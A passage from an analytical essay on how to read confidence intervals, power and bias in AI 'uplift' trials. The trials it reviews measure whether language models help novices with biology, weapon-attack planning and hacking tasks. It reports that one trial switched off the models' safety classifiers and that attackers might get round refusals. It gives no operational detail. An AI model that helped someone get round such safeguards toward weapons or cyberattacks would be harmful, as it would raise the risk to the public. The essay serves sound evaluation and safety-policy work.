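A developer that wants to claim uplift is below the threshold on every task does not need this correction. If the claim is false, uplift on at least one task is above the threshold, and that task's upper bound will fall below the threshold at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other tasks to pass as well can only make a false claim rarer. However, a harmless model also has to pass every test. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it will pass all five only 33% of the time.

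The Amazon rule combines the two kinds of claim. Counting uplift on any score calls for a correction, but requiring uplift in both writing and revising a plan does not.

The correction can also make a model look safer than it is. A developer that adds ten tasks nobody could complete will lower every corrected lower bound without learning anything about the original tasks. A finding of "no significant uplift after correction" is then weak evidence that the model is harmless.

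Researchers sometimes compare several models with one control group. *Simultaneous confidence interval construction for many-to-one of proportion ratios* uses the Bonferroni correction and Dunnett's method for this. Dunnett's method is usually a little less strict because it accounts for the shared control group. Researchers can also pool the tasks in one statistical model, as Hong and colleagues did. Pooling usually gives a narrower interval for average uplift, but an average can hide a large effect on the one task that matters most.

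### How many people a trial needs

On the log scale, the number of people needed in each arm is about

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₀)/p₀] / [ln(true ratio / threshold)]².

For a one-sided 95% bound, z_α is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the bound falls on the correct side of the threshold, z_β is 0.84. The p's are the expected success rates with and without the model.

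| Aim | Success rate without the model | True ratio | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a ratio above 1 | 20% | 3 | 24 |
| Show a ratio above 2 | 20% | 3 | 176 |
| Show a ratio above 2.8 | 20% | 3 | about 6,100 |
| Rule out a ratio of 2.8 | 20% | 1 | 47 |
| Rule out a ratio of 2.8 | 6.6% | 1 | about 165 |
| Rule out a ratio of 2.8 | 1% | 1 | about 1,150 |

The number of participants a trial needs depends mostly on how far the true ratio is from the threshold. Halving that distance on the log scale quadruples the number. A trial large enough to show that a model helps will often be much too small to show that it helps by more than the developer's threshold, and if the true ratio is only just above the threshold, no affordable trial can show that it is.

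Low success rates are the other main reason a trial needs more participants. Hong and colleagues planned for a success rate of 18.8% in their internet-only arm but observed 6.6%, the rate used in the table. Researchers can reduce the risk of such a shortfall by running a pilot or choosing an easier proxy task, although an easier task may be less informative about real attacks. They can also assign more people to the arm where they expect fewer successes. In the 2-of-10 example, assigning 14 of the 20 people to the internet arm would reduce the variance by about 15%. If people work in teams, researchers have to multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the team size and r is the correlation between teammates' outcomes.

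### Why significant results from small trials overstate the effect

Suppose a model's true ratio is 1.5, and many researchers run trials with a standard error of 0.68, as in the 2-of-10 example. The one-sided lower bound exceeds 1 only if the estimate is above 3.1, so every significant estimate will be at least twice the true ratio. About 15% of the trials will be significant, with a typical estimate of 4.4. With ten times as many people in each trial, 59% will be significant, with a typical estimate of 1.7.

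Statistically significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Van Zwet and Cator proved in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) that the exaggeration grows as power falls. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a simulation by Gelman and Carlin in which a study with 6% power exaggerated the effect almost tenfold when its result was significant, and 24% of significant results had the wrong sign.

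Such low power is common. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) analysed 23,747 medical trials and estimated that the median trial had a 13% chance of detecting the true effect. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average.

The exaggeration remains even if readers use the lower bound. Across all the small trials in the example, the one-sided 95% lower bound is above the true ratio 5% of the time, as it should be. All of those errors occur in significant trials, so among significant trials the bound is too high 34% of the time. With ten times as many people, that share is 8%. Stricter significance levels and corrections for multiple tasks reduce false alarms, but they also make the estimates that are still significant more exaggerated.

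A significant result from a small trial may be significant only because chance inflated it. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) therefore describes it as a fallacy to trust the result more on the grounds that only a strong effect could show up among so few people. Researchers who use an inflated estimate to plan the next trial will recruit too few people. If they expect a ratio of 3 from a 20% baseline, they will recruit 24 people per arm, but if the true ratio is 1.5, they need about 240.

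The bias is downward when people see only the reassuring trials. If a model triples success and the standard error is again 0.68, about half of the trials will find no significant uplift, and the typical estimate among those will be only 1.8. A developer that published only these trials would make the model look much safer than it is. Registering every trial in advance and publishing all the results would remove both biases.

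When only a selected result is available, van Zwet and colleagues suggest shrinking it toward no effect by an amount learned from their collection of medical trials. Shrinkage is sensible for a surprising result from a small trial. But most of the medical trials tested treatments with modest effects, and nobody knows whether AI models' effects on malicious users will be similarly modest.

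## Published uplift trials read at three points

Real uplift trials present decision-makers with the same problem as the invented trial with 40 people per arm. Some papers report a confidence interval, but for others readers have to work out a rough one from the counts. Most of the trials concern biology, and most tested models that were current in 2025 or earlier, so their results don't cover the stronger models that developers have released since.

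### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial in mid-2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks with harmless materials. Together, the tasks resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. People in the model arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous questions.

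The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of 77 people (5.2%) completed them with the models, and five of 76 (6.6%) without. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the lower bound, the models would have cut novices' chances of success by about three-quarters. At the point estimate, they would have cut them by about a fifth, and at the upper bound, they would have multiplied them by about 2.6.

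Nine successes in total are too few to distinguish these possibilities well. If one more person in the model arm had finished, the ratio would have been about 1 and the upper bound about 3.1.

The researchers had expected many more successes. They assumed from pilot simulations that 18.8% would finish without the models and 40.4% with them, and they recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Biology experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, or a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. For an odds ratio of 3, or a rise to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

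The trial was designed to detect a gain of 21.6 percentage points in the success rate, which is a ratio of 2.15. It ruled out a gain of that size, since the observed difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. It did not rule out the planned ratio, because the observed interval for the ratio includes 2.15. The upper bound of 6.9 points offers some reassurance about how many more novices would succeed at these tasks, but the trial offers no such reassurance to a reader who plans to apply the ratio to real attackers.

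The trial's pre-registered test was one-sided, so it could show that the models helped but not that uplift was small, which is what people want to use the trial to show. A trial would need about 360 people per arm, nearly five times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate if the models had no effect and 6.6% of each arm succeeded.

### Pooling the five tasks

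More people completed individual tasks than completed the whole sequence, so the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis. They assumed that the models' effects on different tasks are related, so data from tasks with many successes inform the estimates for tasks with few. They also allowed for differences in participants' skill. The table gives the ordinary results for each task and the pooled estimate for a typical new task of the same kind.

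| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Typical task, pooled (credible interval) | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The last two rows have the same upper bound by coincidence. The pooled analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the ratio for a typical task is above 1. This is decent evidence of some uplift, but it falls short of the 95% that a lower-bound rule would usually require. The researchers chose this analysis after they knew how few people had finished, which is a reason for caution, but the alternative versions they tried gave similar pooled estimates.

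The published interval implies a probability of about 13% that the ratio exceeds 2 and about 1.5% that it exceeds 2.8. By the cost formula, a developer with a threshold of 2 should restrict the models if a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. With a threshold of 2.8, a miss would have to be more than about 65 times as bad.

Hong and colleagues conclude that uplift on an average task was probably modest, citing the upper bound, which they say excludes effects above 2.6. The upper bound is the correct one to use for a reassuring claim. Relying instead on the ratio of 0.79, or on the absence of a significant difference, would claim much more than the data support. The reassurance also applies only to the average task. The upper bound is 3.29 for virus production alone and 4.43 for RNA measurement.

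Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with the models completed the cell-culture task, compared with 62.5% of those without. The ratio is 1.28, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.63, so even the lower bound indicates uplift. But the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, and having a model may have affected who kept attending. When they included everyone, the lower bound was 0.97.

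Partial progress gives more information than a pass or a fail when few people finish. The researchers recorded 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model arm reached the step. Depending on the task, the probability that the models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. This matters if a determined attacker would keep going beyond eight weeks, although the trial can't show how many of those who got further would eventually have finished.

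### Ten people at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a much smaller pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Anyone who failed could try once more.

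The researchers published each person's results but no intervals. The table adds intervals by Koopman's method.

| Definition of success | With the model | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 (0.62 to 18) |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 (0.54 to 3.7) |
| Finished, and a test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 (0.44 to 5.7) |

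Results from the same ten people can therefore support a headline of "three times as likely to succeed" or "a third more likely". The results are consistent with uplift, as the researchers say, but every row is also consistent with a model that makes novices less likely to succeed. The upper bounds allow effects large enough to worry almost anyone. Laboratory staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are probably higher than unaided novices would achieve.

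The researchers do not think this is a serious failing. They argue that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation, and that a study should instead describe in detail where a model helps or misleads its users. In an earlier version of their set-up, for example, a model repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observations like this can help a developer design safeguards, but they are much less helpful for deciding whether uplift is above a threshold. Variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, not to stop calculating the uncertainty.

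As a rule of thumb, the researchers suggest putting one person in the model arm for each attempt a determined attacker would make before giving up. If the attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, that means about 100 people. If the true success rate were 1%, a group of that size would still have a 37% chance of containing no successes. The rule is therefore a reasonable minimum for spotting rare successes, but it would not be enough to measure how often they occur.

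### Questions answered on a computer

Models helped novices much more when the work was on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 novices on problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In the main result, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

These figures are odds ratios, so reading them as "times as accurate" overstates the effect a little. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, and they rise faster than the success rate. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. At a starting rate of 5%, the odds ratio converts to a risk ratio of about 3.6, with an interval from 2.4 to 5.3, so accuracy more than doubles even at the lower bound.

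People with models scored higher on seven of the eight test sets. On a test of practical virology problems, novices averaged 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without AI averaged 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them. On the eighth test set, a long virology design problem, people with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper for that problem, and they suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a model.

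The interval is probably less reliable than its narrow width suggests. Ten people without science backgrounds answered almost all the short questions, alternating between working with and without models. Based on the published task allocation, they produced nearly nine in ten of all the answers. Comparing each person with themselves is a good way to control for ability, but ten people are a small sample of novices, however many questions they answer. The other 47 participants mostly did one programming task each.

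However, the participants may not have used the models as effectively as possible. On one set of practical biology questions, the best model working alone scored 60.5%, while novices using models scored 42.2%. A novice who trusted the model more might have done better. This is the elicitation sense of "lower bound", and it suggests that the models could provide more uplift than the trial measured.

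Participants in this trial and in the laboratory trial at Active Site used several of the same models, yet the risk ratio on the computer tests is about 2.6 times the pooled ratio in the laboratory. A rough 95% interval for that comparison runs from 1.2 to 5.4, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It more likely arises because answering questions is a weaker proxy for making a weapon than laboratory work is. A developer could have ruled in a doubling of uplift with one proxy and failed to with the other, even if the models were the same.

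### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

Some of these arguments are older than the trials above. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone wrote answers to five tasks that covered stages from choosing a biological agent to releasing it, and blinded experts marked the answers out of 10.

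GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. The biologists used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one, so the biologists' larger gain may have come from the version and not from their expertise. None of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

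OpenAI applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons. It compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, for a total of 50 comparisons. If it counted all of them, each had to be significant at the 0.1% level. With 25 people on each side, an average would have to rise by about 0.9 standard deviations to pass, compared with about 0.5 without the correction. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

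That footnote makes it possible to estimate the missing interval. OpenAI used one-sided tests, and with groups of this size an estimate is significant at the 5% level only if at least 1.68 standard errors above zero. If the footnote refers to the biologists, the standard error of their 0.88-point gain was at most about 0.52. The two-sided 95% interval would then be no wider than −0.2 to 1.9 points. "At most a mild uplift" is a claim about the upper bound, and a gain of nearly two points out of 10 doesn't sound mild. OpenAI was unsure what size of gain would be dangerous.

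Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the study should leave people more worried than comforted. He said the Bonferroni correction is for researchers who test many hypotheses and report the one that worked, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He is right that the correction is a poor reason to dismiss an overall gain, though it would suit a claim that GPT-4 helps with one particular task picked out of the results.

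Marcus also objects that a study with 25 people in each group cannot prove that there is no effect. That is true, though a low enough upper bound could have shown that any effect was small.

Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On each of the five tasks, more biologists scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and he compares this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 biologists did every task, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, it would tend to lead on all five. He also points to one task on which four of 25 biologists reached that score with GPT-4 and one of 25 without it. The ratio is 4, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 26, and he chose the task after seeing the results.

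OpenAI had already partly agreed with its critic, writing that in tests of dangerous capabilities "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives", and that common statistical methods mainly guard against false positives. Yet its own correction made false negatives more likely. A developer that waited for significance at the 0.1% level before acting would be treating a false positive as 999 times as bad as a false negative.

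### Four kinds of weapon

The Amazon trial by Gupta and colleagues is much larger, with 527 people planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Its participants had some relevant education but were not experts. For each kind of weapon, about 45 people wrote a plan with the model and about 90 wrote one without it. Half of those 90 revised their plans with the model the next day.

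Only the radiological plans met the researchers' rule for material uplift. This means that for at least one score, the lower bound was above zero and the point estimate was at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. The model also improved some parts of the revised chemical plans, but not enough to meet the rule.

The results for the other three kinds of weapon are harder to interpret. A score can fail the rule because the rise is small, because it is uncertain, or because the model helped with new plans but not with revisions. In at least one domain, the effects on new and revised plans were significant in opposite directions. Failing the rule does not put an upper bound on uplift, so "no material uplift" for biological plans does not mean that the trial ruled out a rise of 10%. The same applies to Amazon's retest with added safeguards, in which the model no longer met the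 rule for radiological plans.

### Trials of hacking

Researchers have begun to run similar trials for cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted three simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. Half of the participants had access to AI models.

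On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, though the estimates were generally not statistically significant. If about half of the participants were novices, a 95% interval around the 18 points would extend roughly 20 points either way, from −2 to 38. The effect on novices would then range from no help at the lower bound to enabling more than a third of them, at the upper bound, to complete an attack they would otherwise have failed.

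Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. If none of 78 people with AI completes an attack, the 95% upper bound on their success rate is about 4%, so the models could have added at most a few successes per 100 people. But the ratio of success rates with and without AI would be almost impossible to estimate.

Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, and they suggest that it gave people the basic skills and the motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not significant either. The models refused requests from half of the people with AI, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards, unlike the laboratory trial at Active Site.

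The reassuring part of this result was soon out of date. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI agents with the human participants. It concluded that the AI of April 2026 made hacking abilities available to far more people than the models of 2025 had. Even a tight upper bound from the first trial would have applied only to the older models.

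Matching similar participants can also make a trial more precise without adding people. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a study of penetration testing, in which people look for weaknesses in a network with its owner's permission. The researchers paired 40 participants by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair access to an AI coding agent. If results within pairs have a correlation of 0.5, 20 pairs give about as much information as 80 unmatched people. The analysis should still use the number of people or pairs as its sample size, even though each participant could report several weaknesses.

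### The trials side by side

The choice of threshold affects which of these trials is conclusive. At a ratio of 2, the lower bound for the computer-based tests is above the threshold, and no trial has an upper bound below it. At 2.8, the lower bound for the computer-based tests is no longer above the threshold, while the upper bound for the laboratory trial at Active Site is just below it, though that bound applies only to average uplift. The studies that report points instead of ratios need a threshold in points, and none of their researchers has justified one by linking it to actual harm.

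In the table, the Los Alamos interval and the bounds for OpenAI and RAND come from the calculations above. The RAND figures assume half the participants were novices. A dash means the result is a comparison with a rule and has no upper bound.

| Trial and outcome | People | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound | Strongest claim that the model helps | Strongest claim that uplift is limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
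| Hong and colleagues, core tasks | 153 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 2.62 | None | Completion rose by a factor of less than 2.7 |
| Hong and colleagues, typical task | 153 | 0.74 | 1.42 | 2.62 | The models probably helped (85.5%) | Average uplift was below 2.7 |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, first attempt | 10 | 0.62 | 3.0 | 18 | None | None of practical use |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, odds ratio | 57 | 2.63 | 4.16 | 6.87 | Accuracy on tests at least doubled | The odds of a correct answer rose less than sevenfold |
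| OpenAI, biologists' accuracy out of 10 | 50 | −0.2 or higher | 0.88 | 1.9 or lower | Total accuracy rose, by a one-sided test | The gain was less than about 2 points |
| Gupta and colleagues, radiological plans | 120 | Above 0 | At least 10% of the scale | – | At least one score rose materially | None |
| Aguirre and colleagues, novices on the easiest attack | About 80 | −2 points | 18 points | 38 points | None | The gain was less than about 40 points |

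## Errors the interval leaves out, and how to word the result

The intervals in the published trials account only for how much the result would vary between different groups of volunteers. A trial can also mislead because the volunteers used the model badly, the task was unrealistic or the model is out of date, and making the trial larger doesn't reduce these errors.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers and describe nine problems with uplift trials in the May version of their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. They sort the problems by whether they affect what a trial measures, how fairly it compares the two arms, or how far its result applies elsewhere. They left out a standard fourth category, errors in statistical estimation, because the problems the researchers raised were of the other three kinds. This suggests that people who run uplift trials seem to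 worry most about errors that confidence intervals don't include.

### Errors that make uplift look too small

Participants may not know how to use a model well. One researcher at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Hong and colleagues gave everyone in their laboratory trial four hours of training, but 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Heavier users were not significantly better at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.39 and an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but the interval is also compatible with a substantial benefit.

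Refusals also reduce measured uplift. Suppose a model refuses to help half of the participants and triples the success rate of the rest. The trial will find a ratio of 2. That is correct if the developer will release the model with the same safeguards and attackers can't get round them, but if attackers can, the correct ratio is 3. The size of this error varies between trials. The laboratory trial was run with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and Scale Labs, which helped run the computer-based biology trial, reports that refusals seem to have mattered little there. A provider can also change a model during a trial. One researcher noticed "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" and no longer had access to the earlier version.

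If people in the control arm secretly use AI, the two arms become more alike. When a share c of them do so and benefit fully, a true ratio R will appear as

R / (1 − c + cR).

If a quarter of the control arm cheats by using AI, a true ratio of 2 appears as 1.6. In the laboratory trial, only four of the 76 people in the control arm admitted to using AI. That much cheating would reduce a ratio of 2 to 1.9, and excluding those four people changed none of the conclusions.

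Attackers may have more time than volunteers. Participants in the laboratory trial had about 156 hours and were not allowed to study at home. But more time doesn't always increase uplift, because people with only the internet may catch up. Participants in the model arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and that lead matters less to an attacker who has a year.

By the time a trial is published, the models it tested are usually old. In the laboratory trial, GPT-5 became available to participants only two weeks before the trial ended, and the results appeared six months later. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in a day, but to repeat an uplift trial they have to recruit new participants.

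A trial also usually covers only one route to harm. As one of the interviewed researchers pointed out, finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

### Errors that make uplift look too large

Written tasks can exaggerate uplift, as the gap between the computer-based trial and the laboratory trial suggests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but METR (2026) notes that it was unclear how much this would help a novice in a laboratory. Attack plans are also hard to grade because nobody can carry them out to check whether they would work.

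Supplying materials to participants exaggerates the difference in success rates more reliably than the ratio. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and simplified the cloning task, so nobody could fail for lack of equipment. Suppose that in a trial like this 10% succeed without a model and 25% with it, but only one in five real attackers could set up the laboratory, whether or not they had the model. The real success rates would be 2% and 5%. The difference falls from 15 percentage points to three, but the ratio is still 2.5. If the model also helps people obtain materials, the ratio from the trial is too low.

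| Source of error | Usual effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|
| Participants use the model unskilfully | Too low |
| The model refuses, but attackers could get round the refusals | Too low |
| The control arm secretly uses AI | Too low |
| Participants have less time than attackers | Usually too low |
| Newer models are more capable | Too low for the newer models |
| The task is written instead of practical | Too high |
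| Researchers supply equipment and materials | Difference too high, ratio uncertain |
| Participants expect AI to help, or not to | Either |

Most of these errors make uplift look too small, but counting them is a poor way to estimate their combined effect. In a trial of written plans, the error from using a written task could outweigh all the others.

### Wrong advice in the laboratory trial

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a new analysis of the laboratory trial based on participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. The analysis began with a part of the cloning task that needed no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17, and a suitable method for joining them, before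 starting the practical work.

In the model arm, 60 people requested materials, and the original paper counted only four of them as choosing wrongly. But many of the other 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the practical step could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) using the original count.

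Some readers had taken the trial as evidence that the main obstacle for novices is practical skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. The new analysis weakens that interpretation. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 often gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already reported that they often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. The 2026 models give more accurate advice, no longer make several of the serious mistakes, and cope better with badly written prompts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments.

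If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. The published risk ratio of 0.85 implies that 14 people in the internet arm completed it, so the ratio would have risen to about 1.8, above the task's upper bound of 1.69. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at practical work, and some of the wrong choices may have been the participants' own. But a larger trial in 2025 would only have given a more precise estimate for models that often gave wrong advice, without revealing the problem.

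### Widening the interval

Analysts can include such errors by multiplying the trial's ratio by a correction factor that has its own range. The laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. As an invented example, suppose experts judge that skilled users with a current model would get 1.3 times as much uplift, with a 95% range from 0.8 to 2.1. The range extends below 1 because some errors, such as those from supplied materials, may have made the trial overstate uplift.

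The new estimate is 1.42 × 1.3, or about 1.8. To find its range, analysts combine the two standard errors on the logarithmic scale:

SE = √(SE_trial² + SE_correction²).

A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so dividing the width of each interval on that scale by 3.92 gives standard errors of 0.32 for the trial and 0.25 for the correction. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 0.41, so the combined 95% range extends by a factor of about 2.2 on either side of the estimate, from 0.8 to 4.

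| Analysis | Lower end | Estimate | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 0.74 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Correction of exactly 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Uncertain correction centred on 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Correction of 1.3 (0.8 to 2.1) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4 |

The upper end rises from 2.6 to 4, while the lower end hardly moves. Raising the estimate lifts both ends and adding uncertainty pushes them apart, so the two changes nearly cancel at the lower end and add up at the upper end. A developer that looks only at the lower bound would barely notice the correction, even though the probability that the ratio exceeds 2 has risen from about 13% to 40%, and the probability that it exceeds 2.8 from 1.5% to 14%.

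Basing a release decision partly on a correction factor set by expert judgement is easier to defend than leaving the correction out, which assumes a factor of exactly 1 with no uncertainty. The compensation programme for nuclear workers already widens its range for errors of this kind. IHME's method, which widens intervals according to how much studies disagree, would be less useful here because trials that all recruit unskilled users may produce similar results.

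Some evidence can help analysts choose the factor. On one set of questions in the computer-based trial, the best model working alone scored 1.4 times as high as novices using models, which suggests how much those novices lost by using the models badly. Experts can also examine transcripts, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. The formula assumes that the correction and the trial's sampling error are independent. Analysts who use several corrections should check whether they overlap, since a skilled user may also be better at getting round refusals.

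As with a prior, someone other than the developer should choose the correction before seeing the results. The developer should also publish the uncorrected interval, so that readers who disagree with the correction can apply their own.

### Settling the rule before the data arrive

Researchers or developers can change a trial's verdict by choosing the threshold, the bound or the confidence level after they see the results. For the laboratory trial's pooled estimate, either a two-sided 95% interval or a one-sided 99% bound might be reasonable. The 95% interval has an upper end of 2.62, which rules out a ratio of 2.8, but the 99% bound is about 2.9, which doesn't.

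Before the trial, the researchers should therefore register:

- the threshold, and whether it is a ratio or a difference
- which bound they will compare with it
- the confidence level, and whether it is one-sided or two-sided
- the method for calculating the interval, and any correction for multiple tasks
- what counts as success

Researchers may still have good reasons to change their plans. After their trial had ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the yield that counted as success in virus production to a fifth of the original figure. They did this before they knew who was in which arm, and they reported the change, so readers have little reason to suspect that they chose the new figure to favour a result.

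*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for similar commitments in reports on tests of AI models. Developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would falsify their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. They should also describe notable disagreements about what the results mean. The standard covers only how well developers report a test, so a poor test can satisfy it.

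After the trial, the researchers should publish both bounds, the number of people in each arm and how many of them succeeded. With the counts, a reader can recalculate the interval by another method or at another confidence level. Developers often leave out more basic facts. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that it was often hard to tell from a developer's report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a planning exercise.

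### Three verdicts

A result then gets one of three verdicts. The examples below use a threshold of 2 and a two-sided 95% interval. All three trials are invented, and the third is the earlier one with 40 people per arm.

| Verdict | Condition | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled in | The lower bound is above the threshold | "The model at least doubled novices' success on this task: 120 of 200 succeeded with it and 40 of 200 with only the internet (ratio 3.0, 95% interval 2.2 to 4.0)." |
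| Ruled out | The upper bound is below the threshold | "The model less than doubled novices' success on this task: 44 of 200 succeeded with it and 40 of 200 with only the internet (ratio 1.1, 95% interval 0.75 to 1.6)." |
| Unresolved | The threshold is between the bounds | "This trial does not show whether the model doubles novices' success on this task: 10 of 40 succeeded with it and 4 of 40 with only the internet (ratio 2.5, 95% interval 0.85 to 7.3)." |

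After each sentence, the researchers should name the model, the date of the trial and the safeguards that were active. If they also calculated a widened interval, they should give a second verdict for it. In the example above, the laboratory trial alone rules out a ratio of 2.8, but the corrected result is unresolved.

"Unresolved" means that the trial was too small or too noisy to answer the question, not that uplift is moderate. A developer still has to decide what to do in the meantime.

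### Why "no significant uplift" is not a rule-out

A result is conventionally called "not significant" when its interval includes a ratio of 1, whether or not the interval also includes the threshold. Two of the trials in the table found no significant uplift. The one with a ratio of 1.1 rules out a doubling, but the one with a ratio of 2.5 is compatible with a sevenfold increase.

Conversely, an uplift can be statistically significant even when the trial easily rules out a doubling. Suppose 480 of 2,000 people succeed with a model and 400 of 2,000 succeed without it. The ratio is 1.2, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.35, which excludes both 1 and 2.

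| | Rules out a doubling | Does not rule out a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant | 1.1 (0.75 to 1.6) | 2.5 (0.85 to 7.3) |
| Significant | 1.2 (1.07 to 1.35) | 3.0 (2.2 to 4.0) |

Reports of real trials often blur this distinction. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the laboratory trial found no statistically significant advantage on the three core tasks, and that this gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". The conclusion is fair, but it is supported by the upper bound of 2.62, not by the lack of significance. A trial with ten people would probably also have found no significant advantage, but it would not have justified the same confidence.

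Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier RAND study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. The study found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). Even if all 15 teams were in a single comparison, split 8 and 7, the 95% interval would extend about 1.1 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, which is wide enough to include a large effect.

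Amazon's finding of "no material uplift" for biological plans has the same weakness. In the same trial, experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 19% of biological cases, above the 10% limit Amazon had set for that separate measure. It would be clearer to report that the results did not meet the criterion for concluding that there was biological uplift, and to give the upper bound for each score.

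### The objection to a cut-off

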